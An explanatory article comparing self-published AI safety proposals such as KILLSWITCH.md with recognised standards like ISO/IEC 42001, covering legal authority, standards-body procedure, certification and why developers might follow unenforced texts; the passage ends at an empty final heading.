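# AI safety proposals with no governing body behind them: their influence, their limits and how they compare with recognised standards

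## What is an AI safety proposal with no body behind it?

A *self-published proposal* is a text on how AI systems should be built or used that its authors put online without adoption by any body entitled to make rules or standards. Anyone can publish one, and many people do. It has no *governing body*, meaning an organisation with a set procedure for adopting, interpreting, revising or enforcing a text. Some authors add a notice that their text is not binding, while others put "standard" or "framework" in the title and add no notice.

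Such notices are older than today's AI. In 1994 Martijn Koster wrote up a convention for web robots, the programs that retrieve pages automatically by following links. Some robots had been swamping servers with rapid requests, and others had triggered scripts that took actions, such as casting votes. Under the convention, a site's administrator places a file called robots.txt on the server. A "User-agent" line names a robot, and "Disallow" lines list the parts of the site it should stay out of.

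The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) opens by recording a consensus, dated 30 June 1994, among most robot authors and other interested people on a mailing list. Despite the title, Koster wrote that the document was "not an official standard backed by a standards body", that no company owned it, that it was "not enforced by anybody", and that nobody could guarantee that robots would use it. Robot authors still adopted the convention, 28 years before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a formal specification.

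### Legal force, enforcement and authority

A notice like Koster's can deny legal force, enforcement or authority, and people often confuse the three. A text has legal force if it creates a legal duty to comply, and is *non-binding* if it doesn't. It is enforced if someone detects breaches and acts on them. It is *non-authoritative* if it gives no reason to comply beyond the merits of what it says. Koster explicitly denied official backing and enforcement. He didn't mention legal force, presumably because nobody would have thought a mailing-list consensus was law.

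Whether a rule is binding is a separate question from whether anyone enforces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) sets out why the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's view that a legal duty consists of a sovereign's command plus some risk of suffering for disobedience. A country's highest courts have a duty to apply the law even though they face no sanction if they fail. The law also does not treat murdering and going to jail as an acceptable alternative to not murdering. Sanctions normally reinforce duties that already exist, and pressure alone does not create them, which is why a mugger's threat imposes no obligation. So the lack of an enforcer does not mean that a text is not binding. A text with no legal force can also be enforced, as when an employer adopts a stranger's checklist and dismisses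 staff for ignoring it.

Authority is the hardest of these to define. Hart explained it using the idea of a *content-independent reason*. *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?* (Gur, 2011) quotes the main statements of this idea. On Hart's account, a commander may order different people to do unrelated things, and in each case he intends them to take the order itself as their reason for acting. Joseph Raz, who developed Hart's idea, pointed out that an authority may tell someone to leave the room or to stay in it, and "either way, its command will be a reason".

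To apply Raz's example, suppose an unknown author publishes the rule that AI agents must ask before they delete files, and a week later replaces it with the rule that they must never ask. A developer who had a good reason to follow the first rule has none to follow the second, because her reason was based on what the first rule said. If a court or a safety regulator had made the change, she would have had to take the new rule seriously even if she thought it foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a related point from the philosopher Richard Friedman, that an utterance is no different from advice if the only way to tell whether it is authoritative is to judge its contents. By that standard, a self-published proposal is advice, even if it says "must".

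It is hard to see how anyone's say-so alone could create a reason. Gur responds by separating a strong from a weak sense of content-independence. In the strong sense, the reason for doing an act is simply that the law requires it. In the weak sense, the reason comes not from the content of the particular rule but from something of value in the rule-maker or in having the rule: a fair procedure, a better view of the problem than private people have, or enough prominence to let everyone coordinate. In Raz's example, a chess club's committee limits members to three guests. Three may be a silly number, but members should keep to it because it is good for the club that a committee runs its affairs. Flanigan, in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, defends the more ambitious view that people have genuine reasons to obey the law because it is the law. Whether or not that view is right, a self-published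 proposal is not law, so the strong sense gives no reason to follow it. The sources of value in the weak sense are mostly things a lone author cannot supply.

Coordination can give a proposal something close to authority, even with no governing body behind it. Drivers have a reason to follow a rule to drive on the right, and they would have the same reason to follow a rule to drive on the left. Koster's file name is a bit like that. Another name would have worked, but once most robot authors had agreed to look for robots.txt, site owners had a reason to use it regardless of the name's merits. Economists would call it a *focal point*, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. A convention that people follow widely without formal adoption is a *de facto standard*. Neither requires a governing body. It is therefore safe to call such a text "non-authoritative"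 when it is published, but less safe later, when people may have come to rely on it.

### How an optional source becomes an authority

In *Authority and Authorities*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008) describes one way the change happens. He starts from the distinction between binding authority, which a court must follow, and "persuasive" authority, such as a treatise or a ruling from another state. He thinks the term "persuasive authority" contradicts itself. A judge who is convinced by a foreign court's reasoning is learning from it, as she could from anyone, whereas a judge who follows the court because of who it is defers to it without being convinced. Schauer prefers the term "optional", and his main claim is that a source can be a real authority even when judges are free to ignore it. For example, a judge who distrusts her own grasp of securities law may follow the federal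 appeals court in New York, which has a reputation in that field, even on a point where she suspects it is wrong.

Optional sources can also gain authority over time. English courts once refused to let lawyers or judges cite a secondary work by a living author. In 1945 the House of Lords cited Arthur Goodhart, who was alive, and each later court found it a little easier to do the same. The change went much further in Massachusetts, where the state's two appellate courts have cited Paul Liacos's handbook on evidence, in its various editions, more than a thousand times. The handbook was privately written and no legislature enacted it, yet Schauer thinks only a brave or foolhardy lawyer would argue a point of evidence there without addressing it. In his account, a court that cites a source endorses both that source and the use of sources of its type. After enough citations, leaving the source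 out begins to seem odd, and using it becomes close to compulsory.

Schauer's argument about judges also applies to disclaimers. Courts sometimes try to deny authority to their own words, for example by declaring that a hurried opinion will not count as precedent. He doubts that this works as long as people may still cite the opinion. The Supreme Court tried something similar in *Bush v. Gore*, the decision that settled the 2000 presidential election. Over the next eight years, the Court itself never cited the case, but state courts and lower federal courts cited it 221 times. If the Supreme Court cannot decide how others will use its text, someone who posts an AI safety framework on a free hosting service cannot either.

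It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Schauer argues from examples, and he considers it hopeless to count how often judges defer rather than agree. Lawyers also habitually treat an argument as better because somebody has made it before, which engineers mostly don't. Schauer accepts that authority matters far more in law than in science. His optional sources, such as a prominent court or an established treatise, also began with a good deal more standing than an anonymous web page does.

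### Three current specimens

*KILLSWITCH.md* (2026) is a template for a plain-text file that a developer places in the main folder of a project containing an AI agent (software that can plan and act without continuous human direction). The file lists the conditions under which the agent should stop. In the published example, these include a cost limit of 50 dollars, a daily limit of 200 dollars, an error rate above 25 per cent and five failures in a row. The file also forbids some actions, such as deleting a database or sending bulk email, and sets out three escalating steps: slow down, pause and notify someone, and stop completely.

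It is not immediately clear who issued the specification. In Barchart's press release *Agentik.md Launches Open-Source AI Safety Specifications*, a firm called WellStrategic announced twelve such files, including this one. But Agentik.md's *Knowledge Centre* presents Agentik.md as "the organisation behind" them. The press release and the website also give different repositories for the specification.

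The KILLSWITCH.md website carries no disclaimer. Its banner reads "Open Standard", and a sister page is titled *The AI Agent Safety Standard*. When addressing whether this is an official standard, the publisher calls it "an open specification", in the same category as AGENTS.md (a similar file that holds instructions for AI agents) before OpenAI formally adopted it. This implies that it is not an official standard yet. Under the heading "What regulations require KILLSWITCH.md?" the publisher lists the EU AI Act and several American state laws, a claim that needs checking against the statutes. A notice at the foot of the page offers the web domain for sale under the words "Own the standard."

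The second example, *Three Principles of AI Agents*, is a single web page marked version 1.0, with no author, organisation or date. Its first principle requires an agent to get explicit human approval before any irreversible act. An agent told to send an email, for example, should show the recipient and the text and then wait. The second limits an agent to the minimum permissions it needs for the task, so an agent checking a calendar entry should not request access to the whole file system. The third requires a record that humans can audit later and bars any action that the agent cannot explain. Each principle gives way to those before it. This structure is modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which the companion page, *Three Principles of AI*, invokes. The companion page describes its principles as "proposed" and as "a new ethical framework", whereas the page about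 agents says that its principles "govern" any system that can plan, decide and act autonomously.

The Safer Agentic AI Foundations show more procedure than any of the other texts. *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1* (Watson, Hessami and colleagues, 2024) is a draft by a volunteer working group of 25 experts, and a university repository holds a copy. The group mapped the factors that drive or inhibit safety in AI agents, using a method that it says it had used many times before to produce "global standards, certifications, and guidelines". It described the draft as "a work in progress", asked for comments and informal peer review, and planned full guidelines for November 2024. The procedure is still the group's own, and nobody outside the group has to accept the results.

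Modest notes about a proposal's status are common but far from universal. The clearest recent one is in a fourth text, *AI Human Covenant*, which states that it is neither a technical standard nor "a compliance badge". The second phrase rules out *conformity assessment*, the testing, audit or certification that checks whether a product or an organisation meets a standard. By contrast, *Universal Non-Destruction Constraint (UNDC)* (Kalaukoa, 2026), the work of one named individual, advertises a "mathematically enforced" safety framework.

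### Who issued it, who may change it, who can make it apply

Titles are little help in sorting these texts, because a text from a mailing list or a consultancy can have the word "standard" in its title. It is more useful to ask who issued a text, who may change it and who can make it binding.

A text does not necessarily come from the organisation that hosts it. Kalaukoa's framework appears on a European Commission discussion forum, but that does not make it Commission policy. An unofficial copy can also make a text seem to have no body behind it. Alexander Zacherl runs an unofficial web copy of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with a notice that it is "not an official legal document". The code itself has signatories and a public authority behind it, and the notice applies only to his copy.

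A licence determines who may publish altered versions of a proposal, but not which version is authoritative. WellStrategic released its files under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the text and republish it. Watson and colleagues chose a Creative Commons licence that allows copying but not the publication of altered versions, so revision stays with the group. The authoritative version of *KILLSWITCH.md* may depend on who buys the domain, and nobody can say who would be entitled to issue version 1.1 of the anonymous principles. A *recognised standards body* exists partly to remove this doubt. It is an organisation whose procedure governments or industry accept as producing standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, or the IETF.

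All these proposals depend entirely on their readers to apply them. Agentik.md lists "enforceable" among the virtues of its files because the agent reads the file and respects it "by design", but a developer has to design the agent that way. A developer who does so chooses to apply the text to her own project, and WellStrategic had no power to make her do it.

A developer's own framework differs in this respect. A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on when dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. Here too, the issuer wrote the text and can rewrite it. But Anthropic trains and releases the models the policy covers, so it can carry out the policy without persuading anyone else. It can also judge for itself whether its models are safe. The Future of Life Institute's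 *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) pointed out that Anthropic's policy allowed development to continue for as long as companies considered it safe.

A government-brokered pledge starts with officials bringing companies together to sign a shared text. A single signatory can later withdraw but cannot quietly edit that text. Such pledges are a form of *soft law*, meaning rules or commitments that set expectations but that nobody can directly enforce in court. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the official text that Zacherl copied, is closer to binding law than most. Signatories agree to send a safety report to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for models with systemic risk, before they place such a model on the market, and to report serious incidents. The office can use the code to assess whether they meet their duties under the AI Act.

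Even so, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. EU law reserves a stronger privilege, the *presumption of conformity*, for harmonised standards. Anyone who meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers, unless shown otherwise. A *safe harbour* is a related legal provision that protects those who follow a named or recognised framework. Authors cannot confer either on their own text, because only the law can do so.

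The Safety Standards Policy of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit advocacy group, is hard to classify because it calls for binding law. The institute wrote the policy itself, can revise it at will and cannot impose it on anyone, so on a strict reading it is a self-published proposal like the others. Unlike them, it is addressed to legislators. The institute argued that competitive pressure would make voluntary guidelines insufficient, and it asked for requirements that national or international bodies would enforce. For the most capable systems, the policy's kill switch would be a device that the developer cannot remove and the authorities can operate, whereas *KILLSWITCH.md* is a text file that a developer can delete.

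## How is a recognised standard made, and what does the procedure secure?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that provide or use AI. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation governs its AI work. To conform, an organisation needs an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a way of correcting failures. The standard is voluntary, like a self-published proposal, but national standards bodies had to approve it by vote before publication, under rules its drafters could not waive.

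*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the current rules, but it is newer than the standard. In 2023 the two organisations' joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, still had its own procedures, published in the *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023). The 2026 edition replaced these with a single set for both organisations.

### From proposal to publication

ISO has one member per country, such as BSI in Britain or ANSI in the United States. Members that take an active part in a committee are its *participating members*. The AI committee is SC 42, a part of JTC 1.

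A private person cannot propose a standard. A proposal must come from a national body, a committee, an outside organisation with a formal liaison, or the leadership of ISO or IEC. The participating members then vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes, and four or five of the members in favour (depending on the committee's size) must nominate experts to do the work. A vote against doesn't count unless the member gives a reason.

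Experts write a working draft. National bodies appoint most of them, but these appointees sit in a personal capacity. When the experts agree on a text, the committee's members get at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair decides whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous, so opponents have a right to be heard but no veto.

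The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, and 10 other countries vote, 8 for and 2 against. The draft clears the first threshold with 70 per cent but fails the second, because 11 of the 40 votes are negative. If two of the nine participating members against it had sent no technical comments, their votes would not be counted and the draft would pass, with 9 negative votes out of 38. A minority can therefore block a standard, but only if it gives technical reasons for its negative votes.

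If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, the text normally goes to a final vote with the same thresholds. Members can only accept or reject it, and any comments are held until the next review. The final vote now lasts six weeks. ISO previously allowed two months, so voting on ISO/IEC 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023).

AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page on a British site that tracks AI standards, dates the project's pre-draft stage to 26 August 2020, its draft to 9 November 2022 and its publication to 18 December 2023, almost 40 months in all. The default periods for voting and comment in the current rules add up to only 38 weeks, so drafting and revision probably took most of the time. ISO/IEC now cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to a year. If the 36 months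 had run from August 2020, 42001 would have needed the extension.

### Changing, explaining and contesting the text

The committee must review a first edition within five years of publication, which for 42001 means by 2028, and then confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. A confirmed standard can go up to 12 years before the next review. A revision goes back through drafting and voting.

Users may also disagree about what a clause means. A national body or a certifier can ask for a clarification, and the responsible group has four weeks to answer once it accepts the request. The answer appears on the ISO or IEC website and may not add or change any requirement. No one can issue such a clarification for the anonymous *Three Principles of AI Agents*, so two developers who disagree about which acts are "irreversible" have only their own interpretations.

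Only national bodies can appeal a decision, and they must do so within eight weeks. An appeal against a subcommittee's decision goes to its parent committee, then to a technical management board and then to a council board, whose decision is final. A national body may argue that a committee broke the rules, or that its action harms trade, safety, health or the environment. An appeal about a draft must also involve a question of principle or a risk to the reputation of ISO or IEC. A company or a member of the public who objects has to persuade a national body to take up the case.

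This procedure covers adoption, interpretation and revision, but not enforcement against users. ISO cannot fine a company for ignoring 42001, just as Martijn Koster could not fine the owner of a robot that ignored his robots.txt proposal.

### Why governments treat some standards as international

The status of "international standard" matters because of trade law. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, explain that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to base regulation on international standards. The agreement leaves them some freedom over which standard to choose and how to use it, which has caused friction among WTO members. According to the American government's note *What are International Standards?*, the obligation does not cover standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate,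 and the agreement does not identify the bodies whose standards qualify as international.

A WTO committee filled part of this gap in November 2000 with six principles, which WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) reproduces. They concern how a body works:

- **Transparency** secures early warning. A body should announce a planned standard while changes are still possible, and allow adequate time for written comments.
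- **Openness** secures a seat at the table. Membership should be open to relevant bodies from at least all WTO members, from the first proposal to the final vote.
- **Impartiality and consensus** protect against capture by one supplier, country or region. This principle extends to the fees for documents and to later revisions.
- **Effectiveness and relevance** protect against standards that distort markets or go out of date. Where possible, a standard should specify the performance to achieve and leave the design open.
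- **Coherence** secures one standard where there might have been two conflicting ones, because bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work.
- **The development dimension** protects poorer countries from exclusion in practice, for example when they cannot afford to take part.

A lone author can achieve transparency quickly by posting a draft and inviting comments. Openness is much harder because it requires a membership with a right to vote. Coherence is harder still, because WellStrategic's twelve files and the anonymous principles for agents cover much of the same ground and no one has the job of reconciling them. A body could follow all six principles and still approve a bad standard, because they secure a fair hearing for objections and only the fourth has much to do with whether the text works.

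### Checking who complies

Outsiders need a further procedure, called conformity assessment, before they can trust a claim to meet a standard. Its simplest form is a supplier's own written declaration. The WTO document notes that such systems often depend on market surveillance, substantial penalties for false declarations, suitable regulation and product liability. A developer who claims to follow a self-published proposal makes a similar declaration, usually with fewer of these safeguards.

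For certification, a third-party audit firm examines an organisation's AI management system and issues a certificate if the system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies may check the audit firms. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for these firms (ISO, 2025). It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to IEC (2025), the added requirements support the competence, consistency and reliability of the audits.

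ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, was published nineteen months after 42001. BSI presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, but had already certified businesses to 42001, including KPMG Australia. BSI is Britain's national standards body, and it both publishes 42001 in Britain and sells certification to it. Its warning may still be right, but it also suits BSI as an established certifier, which is a reason to involve others in writing the rules for certifiers.

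A certificate to 42001 shows that an auditor found the required policies and processes in place at an organisation, but it does not show that any particular model is safe. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a practical way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Guidance on schemes for certifying AI systems themselves, ISO/IEC DIS 42007, is still a draft, and ISO lists it as out for enquiry among its members.

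### Patents

Someone who implements a published text may infringe a patent without knowing it. ISO and IEC therefore require anyone who helps prepare a standard to disclose any relevant patents they know of. The proposer then asks each patent holder to state that it is willing to negotiate licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. ISO and IEC cannot publish the standard without these statements unless a council board authorises it. If licences later prove unavailable on those terms, the text goes back to the committee.

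This commitment has limits. A reasonable price can be well above zero, the parties negotiate outside ISO and IEC, and neither organisation checks whether a patent is valid. For 42001, patent disclosures were asked for, and ISO/IEC recorded that they had received no notice of any patent that users might need. But the MIT licence on *KILLSWITCH.md* doesn't mention patents, and no procedure obliges a contributor to disclose one.

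### NIST: an official text without a vote

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is official and free to read, but it isn't a standard in the same sense as 42001. Congress told NIST to produce it. NIST published drafts, held workshops and took comments, then decided on the final wording itself, without a vote by national bodies. NIST is not a regulator, so the framework is voluntary unless another law or a contract gives it legal effect.

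NIST has a governing procedure but answers to a single government. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. An ISO committee would need a revision project and a vote to make such a change. Answering to one government also means NIST can move faster when the technology changes.

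### How standards bodies label text they have not endorsed

Recognised bodies also host many documents they have not approved, and they label them as such. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft with the IETF. It expires after six months unless someone replaces it, and it carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. If no working group has adopted the draft, its page in the IETF's document tracker also carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse it and that it has no formal standing in the standards process. The file name of an individual's draft normally includes the author's surname where an adopted draft has "ietf".

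The IETF publishes its standards in a numbered series called RFCs, which also includes documents that are not standards. An author can submit a text through the Independent Submission stream, where a separate editor decides whether to publish it and the IETF's leadership checks only whether it conflicts with IETF work. If published, the text gets an RFC number, as a standard does. Its opening notice states that it is not a candidate for any level of Internet standard, but a reader who sees only the number will miss this.

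At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, anyone with a free account can join a Community Group and help write a specification. The group must state in its reports that they are neither W3C standards nor on the track to become standards. But contributors sign an agreement covering copyright and patents, so these reports may have better patent protection than a self-published document.

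ISO and IEC also publish documents that rank below an International Standard. A *Technical Specification* suits a subject that is still developing. A *Technical Report* gives information and may not contain requirements or recommendations. A *Publicly Available Specification* meets an urgent market need, and it can be an existing text by an outside organisation. The committee chair can start the eight-week vote on this specification, and approval takes a simple majority of the participating members who vote. Within six years, the committee must convert it into another type of document, or ISO/IEC withdraw it.

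That is probably the most direct way for an outside text to get an ISO label, though the author still needs a committee willing to take it up. ISO/IEC have a separate procedure for organisations they recognise as submitters. An arm of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, used that kind of route for SPDX, a format for listing software components. SPDX became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021.

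### Texts that are between the two

The Linux Foundation also hosts AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI coding agents that the publisher of *KILLSWITCH.md* cites as its model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Others Create Foundation for Standardizing AI Agents* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation, and that OpenAI handed over ownership of AGENTS.md. Anthropic contributed MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to tools and data. In the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement, Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, promised the "transparency and stability that only open governance provides".

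The transfer solves one problem of self-published texts, because AGENTS.md no longer depends on one company's decisions. But the transfer involved no vote by national bodies, and companies that build AI agents founded the foundation that now owns it. Both conventions had also spread before they came under this governing body. The foundation counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers within about a year of that protocol's release.

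The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is at a much earlier stage. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that on 4 August 2026 participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance published the draft proposal, which was written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, a neutral group would analyse them, and everyone would get recommendations they could implement and verify. The foundation compares this to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary and confidential.

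Accounts differ on who published SAFE. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) names the Linux Foundation, whereas the foundation credits the alliance's participants. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) says SAFE would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records, while the foundation's announcement emphasises learning over "blame or enforcement". The two descriptions are compatible if a company accepts the duties when it joins, but the duties would not apply to anyone outside the scheme.

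The draft is called a "request for comments", but it is unrelated to the IETF's RFC series. It came out when the alliance was only a week old. Anyone can comment on GitHub, but the announcement gives no voting rule, deadline or route of appeal. SAFE is best read as a proposal to create a governing body. Support from more than 120 organisations gives it a far better chance of succeeding than an anonymous web page has, though joining the alliance is not a promise to report incidents.

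Companies keep using this route. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) accepted TRACE, a specification for hardware-backed evidence of what AI agents did while running. The firm OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and TII, then contributed it to the foundation.

### The case against the recognised bodies

Of the complaints about this procedure, slowness is the easiest to document. The draft of 42001 that went out for public comment dates from 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public in Britain had until 2 January 2023 to comment. When the standard came out in December 2023, the field had changed a great deal since drafting began.

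The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act by 30 April 2025, and they missed the date. Even adopting a finished text took time. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* records that their joint AI committee, JTC 21, sent 42001 to enquiry as a European standard on 20 November 2025, nearly two years after ISO and IEC had published it. The listing forecast publication for January 2028, but iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* lists a Slovenian edition from May 2026. Adoption as a European standard does not by itself bring the presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and JTC 21 has been writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality-management duties.

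Another objection is the price. ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001 and 159 for the standard covering the bodies that certify organisations against it. It also charges 67 francs for ISO/IEC DIS 42102, a draft on describing AI systems that members are still voting on. A large company can easily afford these prices, but a student or a volunteer maintaining an open-source agent may well give up and use a free text. The objection is stronger when a standard has legal consequences. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release four harmonised standards requested by two non-profit groups, because the standards formed part of EU law.

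Industry influence is harder to measure from the rules alone, but the rules favour those with money and staff. ISO/IEC count experts' time and travel among the costs of the work, and experts or their employers often pay these. New work cannot start without enough interested parties ready to provide people and funds. Experts not appointed by a national body or a liaison organisation may attend a working group only as invited guests, for up to two meetings. Journalists may not attend, and participants may not comment publicly on others' positions, so an outsider cannot easily find out whether a company weakened a clause. None of this proves that companies weakened 42001.

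The strongest criticism of 42001 concerns frontier risks, the dangers that might come from the most capable models. Its introduction discusses opaque automated decisions, machine learning and systems that keep learning during use, and leaves an organisation to manage risk by combining "generally accepted frameworks", other standards and its own experience. The standard names no dangerous capability at which a developer must stop training, so a company could be certified without having such a limit, although the purpose of a frontier safety framework is to set one. The researchers who study these dangers work mostly in AI companies, universities and government institutes, and the route into an ISO working group gives them little reason to spend years there.

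### What defenders can reply

ISO/IEC defend the slow pace of standards-making by saying that consensus is a "necessary condition" for standards that people will accept and widely use, and that serious disagreements need time. This argument has some merit, because a developer who writes a rule in one evening has not had to find out why a hospital, a bank and a regulator would each object to it. ISO/IEC also let a committee save time by skipping the committee draft, publishing a Technical Specification, or going straight from the enquiry to publication if no technical changes are necessary. These shortcuts would help with a new test for AI agents, but much less with a disagreement about whether a developer should have to stop.

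The usual defence of the paywall is that sales fund the system. This is weaker for the international offices in Geneva, which ISO/IEC say are funded mainly by members' dues. But many national bodies earn part of their income from selling standards, and free access would mean replacing that money. Readers can sometimes see a draft without paying. For example, BSI let anyone with a free account read and comment on the draft of 42001.

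Defenders of the procedure can answer concerns about industry influence by pointing to the voting rules. Each country has one vote on the enquiry draft, however many engineers a company sends, and a quarter of the votes can stop the draft. This limits what one company can do, but it is a weaker safeguard if companies in most countries want the same thing. Industry involvement is also useful because practitioners know which requirements they can carry out. Proposals made outside standards bodies are open to industry influence too. Technology vendors drafted SAFE, and a single firm announced the *KILLSWITCH.md* family.

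Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that it was never meant to address frontier risks. It gives organisations of any size a structure to which they can add more specific rules, and a threshold written in 2020 would probably be useless today. That is a fair defence, but someone still has to write the specific rules. A self-published proposal can at least give people a draft to consider while the committees work. The table compares what a user can rely on in a recognised standard and in a self-published proposal.

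| | Self-published proposal | Intermediate draft | Recognised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | *KILLSWITCH.md* | SAFE, as of August 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Who can start one | Anyone | Members of an alliance or hosted project | A national body, committee, liaison organisation or ISO/IEC leadership |
| Who approves it | Its author | Nobody yet; the announcement gives no voting rule | National bodies: two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against |
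| Handling of objections | The author may ignore them | Anyone can comment on GitHub | The committee must respond to comments on drafts; national bodies can appeal |
| Who can change it | Its author, or anyone in a copy if the licence allows | The drafters, after discussion | The committee, through a new project and vote |
| Patents | Usually no procedure | Depends on the host's terms | Participants disclose known patents; holders state whether they will license them |
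| Proof of compliance | The user's own claim | None yet; the drafters want guidance that users can verify | The user's own claim, or an audit by a certifier |
| Time to publish | As little as a day | The alliance published SAFE a week after forming | Almost forty months |
| Price to read | Usually free | Free | 225 Swiss francs |
| Duty to comply | None by itself | None by itself | None by itself |

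## Why would anyone follow a text that nobody enforces?

Neither a self-published proposal nor an ISO standard creates a duty to comply by itself, but people follow plenty of both. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2015) points out in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* that nobody thinks penalties explain all compliance even with the law, and he doubts that they are the usual motive.

A developer might adopt an unenforced text because she finds it convincing, because she expects others to adopt it and gains from doing the same, because it saves her from drafting her own rules, or because it protects her reputation. These reasons often overlap, but they stop applying in different circumstances.

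A developer who finds a text persuasive may follow it whether or not anyone else does. For example, after reading the spending limits in *KILLSWITCH.md*, she may realise that a faulty agent could run up a large bill overnight, and set a limit. But she has no reason to accept the parts that don't convince her, so she may keep the spending limit and delete the ban on bulk email. If most adopters do this, two projects that both claim to follow the file may have little in common.

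A ready-made text can be worth adopting even if it is only adequate. Suppose a small team would need ten days to write its own rules for agents and one day to adapt a template. The team should use the template unless its own rules would be enough better to justify the extra nine days. A large company with unusual systems and a legal department will often prefer to write its own. However, a team that adopts a template to save time may not do much to check that its agent follows the rules.

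Reputation matters most after an accident, when a company that followed a published practice can defend itself more easily than one that followed none. Customers who know little about agents can also ask whether a supplier does what its competitors do. Reputation gives a company a reason to comply only if its customers have heard of the text and can notice a breach. Otherwise the company can claim to follow the text and avoid the cost of doing so.

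### When adopting pays only if others adopt

The table illustrates coordination between two developers who must each decide whether to adopt a published practice without knowing the other's choice. It gives the payoff to one of them in two different games.

| | Coordination game: the other adopts | Coordination game: the other doesn't | Prisoner's dilemma: the other adopts | Prisoner's dilemma: the other doesn't |
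|---|---|---|---|---|
| She adopts | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| She doesn't adopt | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In the coordination game, the practice might be a common format for recording incidents, which is useful if both developers use it and wasted effort if only one does. If a developer thinks the other will adopt it with probability *p*, adopting is worth 4*p* to her on average and not adopting is worth 3 for certain, so she should adopt if *p* is above 3/4.

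Suppose she starts with a *p* of 0.6. Adopting is then worth 2.4, so she stays out. Someone publishes a text recommending the practice, and she now thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the other developer will adopt it. Adopting is worth 3.2, so she adopts. The text changed only her estimate of what the other developer will do, without making the practice any better or adding a penalty.

Developers can coordinate around an unenforced text only if each thinks the others have read it and expect her to act on it. A famous text therefore has an advantage over a better one that few people know. Coordination also gets harder as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each need all the others to adopt the text, and one of them gives each of the other nine an independent 97 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all nine will adopt it is only about 76 per cent.

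The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how people coordinate without talking to each other. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, recount his best-known example. Schelling asked residents of New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged neither. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. These are focal points, and Schelling thought an outsider could create one just by making a suggestion. If a traffic light fails and a bystander starts directing cars, drivers tend to obey his signals. He has no authority, but a driver who sees him wave the other car through has good reason to expect that car to move.

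The legal scholar Richard McAdams applied the idea to legislation in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*. He argues that a law can influence people partly by drawing everyone's attention to one outcome, whether or not they fear sanctions or respect the legislature. If he is right, a text with no legal force could have the same kind of effect, provided enough people notice it.

### When no text is enough

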